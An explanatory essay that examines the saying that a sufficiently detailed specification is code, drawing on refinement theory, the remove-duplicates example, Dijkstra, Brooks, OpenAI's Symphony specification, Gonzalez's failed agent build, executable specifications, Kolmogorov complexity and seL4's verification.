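# Is a sufficiently detailed specification already code? Shared context and the limits of natural-language instructions to AI coders

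## What do "specification" and "code" mean here?

A software specification is a statement of what a program must do. It may be a sentence in an email, a long requirements document, a few sample inputs with the right outputs, a suite of automatic tests, or a formula in logic. Code is text in a programming language that a computer executes, either directly or after another program has translated it. Programmers have a saying that a sufficiently detailed specification is code. Now that language models can write software from a few sentences of English, it matters in practice how much a person has to write down before a machine can build the right program, and at what point that person has written the program.

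The specifier is whoever wants the software, and the implementer is the person or machine that writes it. One person is often both, as when someone writes a small script for their own use, and then most of the specification stays in that person's head. The difficulties start when the specifier and the implementer are different parties and the implementer has only the specifier's words to work from.

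The implementer is increasingly a coding agent. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding-agent adoption on GitHub, defines one as a large language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, towards a given goal. The model only produces text, so an ordinary program runs the loop and the tools. At each step, the program sends the model the task description, some standing instructions and a record of the work so far. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to search the files, edit one of them or run the tests. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and repeats the process, normally until the model judges the task complete. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents a research prototype whose entire loop takes 18 lines of code.

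As an agent works, the compiler reports code that breaks the rules of the language, and tests report failures in whatever someone thought to test. But if the agent has misread the request, it may get no correction. Its code compiles, any tests it wrote from the same misreading pass, and it says it has finished. Some setups have the user approve edits or commands along the way, which helps only if the user reads them closely enough to notice the misunderstanding.

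At some companies, agents already write most of the code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in it because it sells Claude. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution" and concedes that no third party has verified several of the company's internal metrics. The general trend, in which Anthropic's engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing, is easier to believe than the exact percentage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineering work in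 which humans supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method. Engineers are increasingly left to write specifications.

### One specification, many programs

In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, the software writer Hillel Wayne says that a specification corresponds to the set of all programs that satisfy it, and code is one member of that set. In his example, a business person asks for a tool that converts miles to kilometres. A phone app, a terminal command, and a subscription service for large companies would all satisfy the request, but the business person probably wants very few of these. They then add that the tool should be a text box on a website. This excludes the phone app and the terminal command, but still leaves open whether a mile counts as 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 kilometres.

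Adding requirements in this way is called refinement. Each added requirement either shrinks the set of acceptable programs or leaves it unchanged, and refinement can stop before only one program remains. Wayne considers a specification sufficient when it needs no further refinement because the specifier would be satisfied with any reasonable implementation made in good faith. The good-faith condition excludes cases like a converter that also mines cryptocurrency. If the business person is content with any text box that gives roughly the right answer, their two short sentences are sufficient, even though they leave the conversion factor and many other details open.

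An instruction is underspecified when the specifier would reject some of the programs that satisfy it. The same request for a miles converter may therefore be sufficient for a runner planning a route but underspecified for a surveyor. The intent gap is the difference between what the specifier wants and what the instruction states, and it cannot be measured from the instruction alone.

In *Theory of Programs*, Meyer (2015) gives "specification" and "code" the same mathematical definition and argues that any useful distinction between them is relative. For example, an application programmer sees an assignment, the command that stores a value in a variable, as implementation, while the person writing the compiler, which translates the program for the machine, sees it as a specification of what the translated version has to achieve. Some languages accept just the condition that the square of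 the result should approximately equal the input, and let the compiler derive a method for finding square roots.

Meyer is right about this, but the picture of a set and its members still works if we fix the level of description. A Python function is code relative to the request that prompted it, even though the people who built the Python interpreter had choices about how to execute it.

### The remove-duplicates request

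*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." This could mean keeping one copy of each number, so that [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,2,3,4], or discarding every number that occurs more than once, which leaves [1,3,4].

Most programmers would probably assume keep-one, but some people do want drop-all. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) took the example from HumanEval, a popular set of Python exercises for measuring how well models write code. The intended function was drop-all, but its description fitted both readings.

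Choosing a reading does not finish the job. The sentence also leaves these matters open:

- Which copy stays, and in what order the numbers come back. Given [3,1,3,2], a keep-one program could return [3,1,2] (first copies, in their original order), [1,3,2] (last copies) or [1,2,3] (sorted).
- Whether the program alters the original list or builds a new one. If another part of the software is still using the original, altering it can break that part.
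- What kind of object comes back. Python has a "set" type that holds each value once and keeps no order, which would suit some callers and crash one that needs the third element.
- What happens if the list turns out to contain 2.0, or the word "two".
- How long the program may take. Comparing every number with every other works well for five numbers and badly for fifty million.

A specifier who checks only the list [1,2,3,2,4] can't tell whether the code keeps the first copy of each number in its original order or sorts the results, because both give [1,2,3,4].

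An implementer has to settle all of these points. Where the instruction doesn't settle a point, the implementer's choice is a default. Lahiri presents `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))` as a typical response from a language model. It loads the numbers into a dictionary, which holds each key only once and preserves the order in which keys arrived, and then turns the keys back into a list. This code implements keep-one, puts the first copies in a new list in their original order, leaves the original list unchanged, and runs fast on long inputs. If 2 and 2.0 both occur, Python treats them as equal and one of them is dropped. These defaults are sensible, but a user who wanted drop-all gets the wrong answer, with no warning that there was anything to decide.

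Refining this request reduces the number of acceptable results. If the result must be a list without repeats, in any order, then [1,2,3,2,4] has 30 acceptable answers. The keep-one reading permits 24, the possible orderings of four numbers, and the drop-all reading permits 6, the orderings of three. Adding "keep one copy of each number" leaves 24, and adding "in the order in which they first appeared" leaves one. Many programs can still produce that answer. For example, a loop that checks each number against those already seen returns the same list as the dictionary.

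Meyer makes the idea exact. In his definition a specification has a precondition, the set of inputs that the program must accept, and a postcondition, a relation that pairs each input with its permissible results. Leaving aside a condition about the range of states involved, specification 2 refines specification 1 when

- Pre₂ ⊇ Pre₁: it accepts at least the same inputs; and
- post₂ ⊆ post₁ for every input in Pre₁: on those inputs it permits no result that specification 1 ruled out.

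The condition on inputs makes sense because accepting more of them is an extra burden for the implementer, even though it sounds like a relaxation. A program that must also handle decimals must give correct results in more cases, so fewer programs qualify. *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (2025) uses refinement in the same sense and notes that the refined version may have new behaviour on inputs that the original did not cover.

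A refinement can also be impossible to implement. If a specifier demands both keep-one and drop-all, no program can comply, because the result for [1,2,3,2,4] must both contain a 2 and not contain one. The subset rule still counts this demand as a refinement, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Meyer therefore reserves the word "implementation" for a feasible refinement, one that has at least one permissible result for every input it accepts. The contradiction is obvious in a single-sentence request, but in a document of two hundred requirements it may go unnoticed until somebody tries to write the program.

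### What each form can rule out

A specifier can express the same wish in several forms, and each form excludes different unwanted programs. Plain prose is one of these forms, and Leslie Lamport, who created the formal specification language TLA+, estimated in *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?* (2015) that a couple of prose sentences can adequately specify 95% of the code that programmers write. This is one expert's impression, not a measurement, and much of his advice concerns programmers who specify their own code and can fill a gap from memory. The remove-duplicates sentence excludes many programs, including every program that sorts the list and leaves the repeats in, but it cannot exclude a program that fits an unintended reading of the sentence.

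A requirements document rules out such readings by adding sentences, such as "keep the first copy," "preserve the order," and "leave the original list alone." It can also cover things that are awkward to express as inputs and outputs, such as which outside libraries the program may use or what the next programmer should be able to understand. But nobody can run it. Lamport notes that software tools cannot find design errors in an informal specification. He also warns that a long list of desired properties is a poor way to specify a program, because readers struggle to work out from it what should happen in every situation.

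Examples are easy to write, and they settle an ambiguity immediately. The example "[1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,3,4]" rules out keep-one, but it still allows a program that deletes every 2 from any list, or one that returns [1,3,4] whatever the input. An implementer acting in good faith would write neither of those, but might well write a program that sorts its results, which also fits the example.

A test is an example that a machine runs automatically, and an acceptance test is an automatic check that decides whether the specifier accepts the program. Wayne counts test suites as specifications, and as the most common kind written in a formal language. Lamport grants that writing tests forces some thought, but only at the level of code, and he considers tests unlikely to catch faults that appear only occasionally. A test suite covers a finite number of inputs, so a program can pass every test and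 still fail on an input the suite doesn't cover.

A general condition avoids that limit because it applies to any input. Endres and colleagues had GPT-4 write postconditions for the ambiguous HumanEval exercise as assertions, which are checks that run alongside the code. Its keep-one condition was that the input and the result contain equally many distinct numbers, and its drop-all condition was that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input. These conditions separate the two readings, since [1,2,3,4] fails the drop-all condition and [1,3,4] fails the keep-one condition. Both are weak as complete specifications, because a program that returns the list unchanged satisfies the keep-one condition and a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the drop-all condition. The weakest condition is `true`, which, as the paper observes, any implementation satisfies.

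Lahiri's postcondition for drop-all fixes part of this by also requiring every number that occurs once in the input to occur in the result. The empty list now fails for the input [1,2,3,2,4]. But [4,3,1] passes because the condition does not mention order, and [1,1,3,4] passes because the condition does not forbid repeats in the result. The assertions also pass if they run after the program has emptied the original list and returned an empty list, because there is nothing left to compare the result with.

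The same kind of condition can be written in formal logic, in a language designed for verification, so that a program can be proved to meet it on all possible inputs. Lahiri distinguishes such proofs from tests, which check chosen inputs, and from runtime checks, which detect a violation only when some execution triggers it. But a proof doesn't show that the condition is the right one. Someone could prove that a program meets the two-clause drop-all condition on every list of integers, and the program could still return [1,1,3,4]. Lamport says the same of his own field, where a formal specification with a proof of its required properties may be wrong because the requirements are wrong. Translating what a person wants into checkable conditions, which Lahiri calls intent formalization, is therefore a separate problem from checking code against them.

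Domain-specific languages, which are notations built for one narrow kind of task, are at the far end of Lahiri's range. A specification in such a language is complete enough for a machine to generate the code without further decisions by the specifier.

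## Why would a precise specification turn into code?

The saying owes much of its popularity to a strip that programmers usually credit to CommitStrip, a web comic about their working lives. In it, two people discuss a future in which companies write specifications and do without programmers. One of them points out that programmers already have a word, "code", for a specification "comprehensive and precise enough to generate a program".

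For decades, experience supported the comic's joke. Conffab's *Reports of code's death are greatly exaggerated* (2026) describes a series of products that promised to make programmers unnecessary, from the "fourth-generation languages" of the 1980s to recent "no-code" tools. Its writer, a software engineer, would have largely agreed with the comic until late 2025.

The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez still agrees with it. She describes her essay *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), published on her blog Haskell for all, as the comic strip expanded to full length. She wrote it because advocates of coding agents claim to generate software from specification documents alone, and she thinks they hold two mistaken beliefs. One is that a specification is simpler than the corresponding code. Managers who hope to turn engineers into specification writers need this to be true, because their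 plan is only worthwhile if specifying the work takes less effort than doing it. The other is that writing a specification must involve more thought than writing code. Advocates say this to people who worry about the quality of agents' output.

Gonzalez disputes the first belief, arguing that making a document precise enough to "reliably generate a working implementation" turns it into code, or into something that strongly resembles code, such as very formal English. Her argument is about reliability, so it doesn't rule out the good programs that vague requests sometimes produce because the agent's defaults happen to suit the person asking.

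### Dijkstra, Brooks and Reeves

To explain why this has to happen, Gonzalez quotes *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a note from about 1978 by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (number 667 in the series he circulated). Some of Dijkstra's contemporaries wanted machines that people could instruct in their native language. They accepted that such machines would be more complicated, but reasoned that people would have less work to do if the machine did more of it.

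Dijkstra objected that this treats programming as a fixed amount of labour to be shared out. Communicating across the interface between person and machine is also work, and changing the interface can increase the work on both sides. The remove-duplicates request shows how this could happen. A programmer who knows Python can type the one-line dictionary version and know exactly what it will do. Someone who asks in English writes an easier sentence, but must then find out how the machine interpreted the request, notice that the order is wrong, and ask again, while the machine must interpret each new message. Whether the total work increases will vary from task to task. Dijkstra appealed to "sobering experience" and gave no measurements.

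His other argument is that a formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude a great deal of nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He counted it as real progress that high-level programming languages turned many silly mistakes into error messages, where earlier machines had produced wrong answers. English has no such check, so the impossible demand for both keep-one and drop-all is still grammatical.

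Dijkstra supported this by arguing that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that progress had to wait for the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. Historians would dispute most of this history, but it is harder to argue with his remark that symbols let schoolchildren do what once took a genius.

He also suspected that machines programmed in our native languages would be as difficult to make as to use. Engineers have now made them, but Gonzalez relies on his suspicion that they would be difficult to use.

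Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He divided the difficulties of software into accidental ones, which come from the tools of the day, and essential ones, which belong to the thing being built: its data, the relations among them, and the rules for every case. Better tools reduce only the accidental part. Removing a fraction *a* of the total effort speeds up the work by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), so better tools could make the work ten times faster only if at least nine tenths of the effort were accidental. Brooks doubted that it was. He thought the hard part was deciding what the software should be, and that describing software without its complexity often leaves out its substance too.

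Brooks also discussed "automatic programming", or generating programs from a statement of the problem. He agreed with the computer scientist David Parnas that the phrase had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than those available at the time, and that people usually still had to specify how to solve the problem. He noted exceptions, such as generators for sorting programs, where a few parameters describe the problem and good methods are already known.

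Jack Reeves explicitly identified code with design in *What Is Software Design?* (1992). In other branches of engineering, a design is a set of documents complete enough for someone else to manufacture the product. Reeves concluded that in software, only the source code meets this standard. The compiler does the manufacturing, at almost no cost. On his view, a requirements document or a diagram is an early stage of the design, and programmers who write code are still designing.

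By Reeves's standard, a design is finished only when it leaves the manufacturer no design decisions to make. The remove-duplicates sentence leaves a coding agent at least half a dozen, so the sentence is an unfinished design. The agent does part of the design work, even though it looks like a manufacturer that works from prose.

### The Symphony document

Gonzalez tests her claim on Symphony, a program from OpenAI that manages coding agents. Symphony monitors a project board in Linear, a commercial task tracker, and starts an agent on every open task. It restarts agents that crash or stall, and people review the results. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, describe the project as technically just a file called SPEC.md, which defines the problem and the intended solution. According to the project's introductory page, OpenAI's *Symphony*, readers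 can either run an experimental version in the programming language Elixir or tell a coding agent to build Symphony from SPEC.md in any language they like.

If anything deserves to be called software in the form of a specification, this does. Gonzalez's complaint is that much of SPEC.md is code already. She quotes these passages, among others:

- A list of the 14 fields that Symphony must record for each running agent session, with data types for most of them. One is `turn_count`, an integer, and another is `thread_id`, a string.
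- A formula for how long to wait before retrying a failed task.
- A summary of the configuration settings, which the document itself describes as intentionally redundant, so that a coding agent can implement that part quickly.
- A section of "reference algorithms" in pseudocode, which is text laid out like a program but tied to no particular language. The start-up routine sets up logging, creates a record of the program's state, checks the configuration, stops if the check fails, clears out old working directories, and enters the main loop.

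The retry formula is `delay = min(10000 * 2^(attempt - 1), agent.max_retry_backoff_ms)`, in milliseconds, where the limit defaults to 300,000. The delays before the first five retries are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds. The sixth would be 320 seconds, but the limit cuts it to 300. To turn the formula into Python, a programmer would replace `^` with `**` and adjust a name.

In the line of prose beneath the formula, the maximum delay caps the "power". Read literally, this applies the limit of 300,000 to the power of two and not to the delay itself, so the wait between retries could grow to almost 35 days. Nobody would build that with the formula directly above, but it is a small example of what Dijkstra was talking about, because the sentence sounds fine and it takes the notation to rule out the absurd reading.

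Precise English can do the same job, however. "Wait ten seconds before the first retry, double the wait each time, and never wait more than five minutes" gives the same six delays as the formula with its default limit. Gonzalez could call that sentence formal English, and therefore similar to code. But if every unambiguous sentence counts as code, her claim is true by definition and no document could be evidence against it.

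She also quotes only parts of SPEC.md, which is close to code in some places and far from it in others. It opens with a plain statement of the problem and of what Symphony does not try to do. It repeatedly leaves decisions to whoever builds the program by marking them "implementation-defined", including which commands an agent may run without approval, how the program isolates agents from the rest of the computer, and how a copy of the project's code gets into an agent's working directory. The start-up routine calls nearly a dozen functions by name without giving their contents.

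### How long is the document?

Gonzalez puts SPEC.md at one sixth of the size of the Elixir implementation and considers this already "pretty long" for a specification. On the programmers' forum Lobsters, where she posted the essay as Gabriella439, a reader ran a line-counting tool on the repository and found 3,388 lines of Markdown, the text format SPEC.md is written in, against 16,063 lines of Elixir, or about 21%. This is probably higher than her figure because it includes all the project's Markdown files. The reader concluded that the code is not a line-by-line copy of the document, which is clearly correct, since the document is much shorter by either count.

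Gonzalez answers in the essay that the document is short and doesn't work reliably, so it would need to be expanded. Anyone who kept expanding it would end up like the mapmakers in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, whose perfect map of an empire was the size of the empire. This is a fair warning, but she gives no evidence of whether a reliable version would need two hundred more lines or ten thousand.

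Length is a poor measure of labour, which is what she cares about. A line that specifies how two programs should recover from a lost connection can take longer to get right than fifty lines of routine Elixir. A specification a sixth as long as the program could take as much effort to write, or much less, and nobody has measured how long each took for Symphony.

One participant in the Lobsters discussion had an agent build a prototype from a detailed specification, cleaned up the result, and found the code shorter than the document. Another described the JavaScript standard, which resembles code most of the time and from which several projects have tried to derive a working interpreter. The standard leaves out garbage collection, the reclaiming of memory that a program no longer needs, which every production-quality implementation must have. So a specification can look like code and still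 be much simpler than the finished program. Hillel Wayne's reply to the comic starts from this kind of gap and distinguishes a specification from any single program that satisfies it.

### One failed build

Gonzalez followed OpenAI's suggestion and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in Haskell. The first version had several bugs, which she had to prompt Claude to fix. The program then ran without error messages, but when she gave it a sample ticket asking for a blank git repository (an empty folder set up to record a project's history), the agent it launched kept running silently and made no progress.

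This was one attempt by one agent in one language. Even an agent that builds Symphony correctly four times out of five would have a one-in-five chance of failing a single trial. OpenAI reports better results, with Kotliarskyi and colleagues writing that Codex, the company's own coding agent, built the Elixir version "in one shot" and later succeeded in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python. They don't explain what they counted as success, and they were promoting the project. They also used the results to find ambiguities in the document, so some versions of the text evidently left important points open.

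The two reports may describe different versions of the text. OpenAI kept revising it after Gonzalez published in March 2026. The version in OpenAI's April post includes a rule about limiting agents on each remote machine, which is missing from the same passage as Gonzalez quotes it.

She anticipated two complaints about the experiment. One is that a more mainstream language would have gone better, and she replies that if an agent struggles with Haskell, then agents can't reliably generalise beyond their training data. The other is that she did it wrong, and she invites anyone who thinks so to try it themselves. The invitation is reasonable, and so was her choice of Haskell, since OpenAI left the choice of language open. But her reply about Haskell addresses the agent's skill, not the document's precision. A document that would be sufficient for a competent Haskell programmer does not become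 vague because an agent writes poor Haskell.

The same problem affects her other example. YAML, a widely used format for configuration files, has an extremely detailed specification and a set of conformance tests. Gonzalez says that the vast majority of YAML implementations still don't conform fully, though she cites no figures. If she is right, detail alone doesn't guarantee a correct program. But an implementation that violates a clear rule is evidence that the implementer was careless or overburdened. It doesn't show that the rule was ambiguous or that a better YAML specification would have to be code.

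The Haskell failure can't support her claim without a diagnosis of which behaviour went wrong, whether SPEC.md determined it, and whether the missing sentence would have looked like code. SPEC.md does require Symphony to stop a stalled session and retry if no event arrives for five minutes. A session that keeps sending events without making progress would not trigger this rule. That may or may not be what happened to her.

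### Does writing a specification make people think?

Gonzalez also disputes the belief that specification work is more thoughtful than coding, though she accepts that it is supposed to be. The usual reason for writing a specification first is that people look at a project more critically before they start to code, because once they start, the urge to get something running takes over. Leslie Lamport's case for specifications depends on the same benefit. But the benefit comes from effort, and Gonzalez argues that technology companies now promote specifications as a way to save effort. A team that expects the document to be quicker to write than the code will not do the slow and uncomfortable work that makes a specification useful.

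Her example is the section of SPEC.md on a tool that lets agents send queries to Linear. She calls it a "grab bag" of specification-like sentences and believes an AI wrote it. The list is repetitive, with three items that amount to the rule that each call may contain only one operation. But it also covers bad input, missing credentials and failed connections, so a programmer could build the tool from it despite the repetition and poor organisation.

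Gonzalez goes too far when she says that a document produced under such pressure must be slop, whoever writes it. She needs only the weaker claim that a specification can exist without anyone having thought hard about it, and one poor document is enough to establish that. The Lobsters participant whose code came out shorter than the specification disagreed with her view that specifications don't save time. The participant had found problems early while working on the document, and found more in the agent's first attempt, including places where their own ideas were confused. This is one person's account, but it describes using a specification to think, which Gonzalez never said was impossible.

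### The argument in premises

With the examples set aside, the argument looks like this:

1. To get a satisfactory program reliably, someone must fix every behaviour that the specifier cares about.
2. Only the text of the specification can fix those behaviours.
3. A text that fixes them all without ambiguity is code in all but name.

It follows that if an implementer can reliably produce a satisfactory program from a specification, the specification is effectively code. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

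Brooks gives the best support for the first premise. If a business has eleven rules for refunds, a program that handles nine of them is wrong, and no tool can remove the need to handle the other two. The premise is close to a truism if it covers only what the specifier cares about. Reeves's standard is stricter, because a design that leaves the manufacturer nothing to decide must also settle details the specifier doesn't care about. Someone who wants a miles converter and doesn't mind how it rounds doesn't need a design in Reeves's sense.

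Dijkstra, Reeves and the code-like parts of SPEC.md all support the third premise. Dijkstra gives a reason to expect that people who try to be exact will move towards formal notation, and the retry formula is an example of this. But the premise is weaker than it looks, because "in all but name" can be read to cover any exact statement, including the English sentence about doubling the wait.

The second premise has the least support. Gonzalez argues that no agent can reliably fill in the clarity and detail a document lacks, because agents are not mind readers. This seems obvious for the computer as Dijkstra described it, a faithful slave that carries out nonsensical instructions without noticing. A compiler likewise can't recover what the text leaves out. But a coding agent was trained on a great deal of other people's software, and can often supply what the specifier left unsaid because the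 two share that context.

SPEC.md depends on this in places. It requires a template engine that works like Liquid, an existing tool, but doesn't describe Liquid. For some Codex settings, it gives a command that prints the permitted values. A defender of the slogan can fairly point out that ordinary programs also rely on outside libraries. But a machine can load the library that a program names, whereas "Liquid-compatible" works only if the implementer knows what Liquid does or can look it up.

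The specifier can also settle things after the first version exists. Marc Brooker (2025) thinks most discussions of programming in natural language wrongly imagine a single step from an ambiguous request to a perfect program, and so count every further round of feedback as a failure. He regards those rounds as essential and as what programmers have always done. Symphony also developed this way, since Kotliarskyi and colleagues had two working versions before they wrote the standalone SPEC.md. The document therefore records decisions they had already tried in running software.

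Gonzalez could answer that each round of feedback adds more text, and that the whole conversation ends up as detailed as code. Sometimes it does, but often the specifier sees that the list came back in its original order and accepts it, which settles the order without anyone having described it.

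## Can a complete specification be shorter than the program, or different in kind?

A single genuine exception would refute the claim that every text that fixes a program's behaviour is effectively code. Hillel Wayne thinks exceptions are the normal case. In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, he argues that a specification remains separate from code as long as more than one program satisfies it. Even after the business person has asked for a miles converter in a text box on a website, the page could use plain JavaScript or one of several frameworks, and the answer could appear in a second text box or in a pop-up. The comprehensive specification in the comic would settle all of this, but Wayne replies that the customer often doesn't need one.

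He doesn't think the notation decides the matter either. When programmers write tests in a programming language, he says they are encoding the specification, which still allows many programs. He does agree with the comic that companies will still need programmers, because people who don't program rarely manage to write in formal languages. He cites Cucumber, a tool for writing tests in stylised English, as a failed attempt to get business people to do it.

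A defender of the slogan can reply with Meyer's point that code is a specification for whoever writes the compiler. Two compilers can turn the same C into different machine instructions, but C is still code. So the fact that many programs satisfy a text doesn't by itself show that the text isn't code. A more useful test is whether the text contains a method.

### Sorting without a method

An exact specification for sorting a list of numbers needs two conditions. The output must be a rearrangement of the input, and no number in it may be larger than the one after it. Every list of numbers has exactly one correct result, which for [3,1,2] is [1,2,3].

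The two conditions leave the sorting method open, so insertion sort and quicksort both satisfy them, though they work quite differently. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each into its place among those already sorted. Quicksort picks one number, divides the rest into smaller and larger numbers, and then repeats the process on each group.

Each condition is trivial to meet alone. A program that always returns an empty list produces ordered output, and one that returns its input unchanged produces a rearrangement. Running the two programs in sequence does not sort the input, but requiring both conditions together specifies sorting exactly. A commenter on the Haskell for all essay argued more generally that designers can combine assertions by asserting all of them. The only danger is that nothing can satisfy them all, whereas implementation details can clash in arbitrarily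 complex ways.

An exact specification may even be impossible to implement. Queen's University's *Unimplementable Specifications*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a function called HALTS. It receives a program and an input, and must return true if the program eventually stops on that input and false if it doesn't. Unlike the demand for both keep-one and drop-all, this specification is consistent, and every case has one right answer. But if HALTS existed, somebody could write a program that reads another program's text, uses HALTS to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the new program would stop if and only if it didn't stop. So HALTS can't exist, and it is hard to call a specification a program when no program can satisfy it.

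### Can a machine run the specification anyway?

In the 1980s, formal specification languages looked so much like programming languages that some researchers proposed running specifications directly. Customers could then try out a system before anyone built it. Hayes and Jones (1989), in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*, warned against restricting specification languages to what a machine can execute.

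Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, summarised their case before answering it. They thought that requiring specifications to be executable would limit expressive power and force authors to add algorithmic detail that doesn't belong in a specification. They also thought that running test cases establishes less than proving general properties, that an implementer might copy the structure of an executable specification even where it suits the product badly, and that verifying a program against such a specification would be harder than verifying it against a more abstract one.

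According to a commenter on the Haskell for all essay, the JavaScript standard describes two of the language's data structures, maps and sets, as simple lists of entries, but requires some operations on them to be faster than searching a list. A programmer who copied the description literally would therefore violate the standard.

Fuchs replied to Hayes and Jones by making their examples executable. He used a logic language, in which the author states relations and the machine searches for values that satisfy them. His sorting specification is a single statement that Y is the sorted version of X if X is a sequence of natural numbers, Y is a permutation of X, and Y is ordered. The machine generates permutations and tests each one until it finds one in order, without being given a sorting algorithm such as insertion sort or quicksort.

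This works, but slowly. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion arrangements, so a computer that checked a billion per second could need 77 years to sort them. Merge sort, a standard method, needs fewer than a hundred comparisons. Fuchs described ways to speed up the search, such as abandoning an arrangement as soon as its first two numbers are in the wrong order. But he conceded that executable specifications usually run much less efficiently than proper implementations.

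Fuchs also had to add small details that the originals lacked. Hayes and Jones specified the greatest common divisor of two numbers as a common divisor such that no larger common divisor exists. A search for a larger one among all the natural numbers never finishes, so Fuchs limited the search, using the fact that no divisor of a number exceeds the number itself. Hayes and Jones doubted that such a limit would always be easy to find. Fuchs agreed, and suggested making an educated guess where no limit is known. If the guess is too low, the search stops before it reaches the answer.

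They also disagreed about whether an executable specification can leave choices to the implementer. A sorting specification may allow two records with the same key to appear in either order, and Hayes and Jones feared that an executable version would allow only one. Given the records (2,b), (2,c) and (1,a), Fuchs's version returns both permitted results, leaving the implementer free to produce either.

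Fuchs shows that many exact specifications can run without much change, but Hayes and Jones's argument requires only that some can't, and HALTS is one of those. *Agile Specifications* (2009) reported that two decades of advances suggested interpreters for programs containing declarative specifications might be possible after all. Fuchs still distinguished specifications from implementations, both by their purpose and because an implementation has to use time and memory efficiently.

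### A sentence shorter than any program that meets it

The specification and the program for sorting are both short. To show how much the two lengths can differ in other cases, we need a measure of how short a program can be. For a fixed programming language whose programs are written as strings of bits, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. A billion bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A string of a billion coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a billion, because it has no pattern to exploit and the program has to contain nearly all of it.

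Now take this specification: "Print the first n-bit string that no program shorter than n bits prints." Here "first" means first in numerical order.

1. The string exists. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 bit strings shorter than n bits, so there are at most that many programs, and each prints at most one string. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so at least one is left over.
2. The specification permits exactly one output, since only one of the leftover strings comes first.
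3. The specification is short. Only the number n changes from one case to the next, and writing n takes about log₂ n bits.
4. Every program that prints the string has at least n bits, because the specification excludes every string that a shorter program prints.

For n = 1,000,000,000, the sentence has fewer than a hundred characters, while every program that satisfies it takes up at least 125 megabytes. Such programs exist, because a program can simply contain the string and print it.

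This is close to an old paradox that Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory, discusses in his 1993 lecture *The Berry Paradox*. The phrase "the first positive integer that cannot be specified in less than a billion words" seems to specify that integer in far fewer words. Chaitin removes the vagueness by replacing words with bits of computer program. The contradiction then disappears, because the English sentence isn't a program. To carry it out, a machine would have to know which of the shorter programs eventually print something and which run forever, and no general method can tell, by the earlier argument about HALTS. If some program could work out the string from the sentence, that program together with the number n would be a short program for the string, and no such program exists.

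Chaitin also shows that for large n nobody can prove that a given string is the right one. Suppose we could prove, from a set of axioms with a mechanical proof checker, that a particular string can't be printed by any program shorter than n bits. A program could then check every possible proof, starting with the shortest, and print the string from the first proof of this kind. It would need only the checker and the number n. If the checker takes a million bits and n is a billion, the program takes about 1,000,030 bits, yet it prints a string that supposedly needs a billion. So if the axioms prove only true statements, no such proof exists. An implementer could deliver the right program by luck, but the specifier could never prove from those axioms that it was right.

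So a complete specification can be shorter than the program by any margin. But nobody wants this string, and the example doesn't contradict the comic, which refers to a specification precise enough "to generate a program". No machine can generate a program from this specification.

### The sizes of a real specification

In *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?*, Leslie Lamport gives a more useful example of a short specification. He wrote a program to lay out TLA+ formulas neatly on the page. It was supposed to align them the way the user intended, but nobody can specify that precisely, so he settled for six alignment rules. He found them much easier to understand and debug than the 850 lines of code, although the rules rely on terms he had to define elsewhere.

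A better-documented case is seL4, a microkernel, or small operating-system core with unrestricted access to the hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof that the kernel's C code always follows an abstract specification. They wrote the proof in Isabelle, a program that checks every step. Between the specification and the C code, they placed a version in the programming language Haskell, which a tool translated into Isabelle. They call this version the executable specification.

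| Level | Lines as written | Lines in Isabelle | How the kernel chooses the next thread to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 (Isabelle) | 4,900 | Any thread that is ready, or the idle thread |
| Executable specification | 5,700 (Haskell) | 13,000 | By priority, with threads of equal priority taking turns |
| Implementation | 8,700 (C) | 15,000 | The same policy, with pointers and arrays |

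The abstract specification is a third as long as the C code when both are expressed in the same notation, and more than half as long when we compare the lines people wrote. It gives the exact binary format of every request to the kernel, because other programs depend on that format. It saves space on details that don't matter to the kernel's users, such as which thread runs next.

These figures also cover labour, on which Symphony has no data. The abstract specification took about four person-months, while the Haskell and C versions together took 2.2 person-years, including the design. This difference overstates the saving, because the four months don't include much of the work of deciding what the kernel should do. When the verifiers wrote the abstract specification, the team had already built an early kernel in Haskell, and the developers were still completing the design.

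The team also didn't get the specification right at the first attempt. Proving that the Haskell version followed it led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of them related to bugs. Work on the C code then forced further changes to the specifications. In 34 cases, a restriction in the implementation, such as the largest permitted identifier for a memory space, became part of the specification because users needed to know about it.

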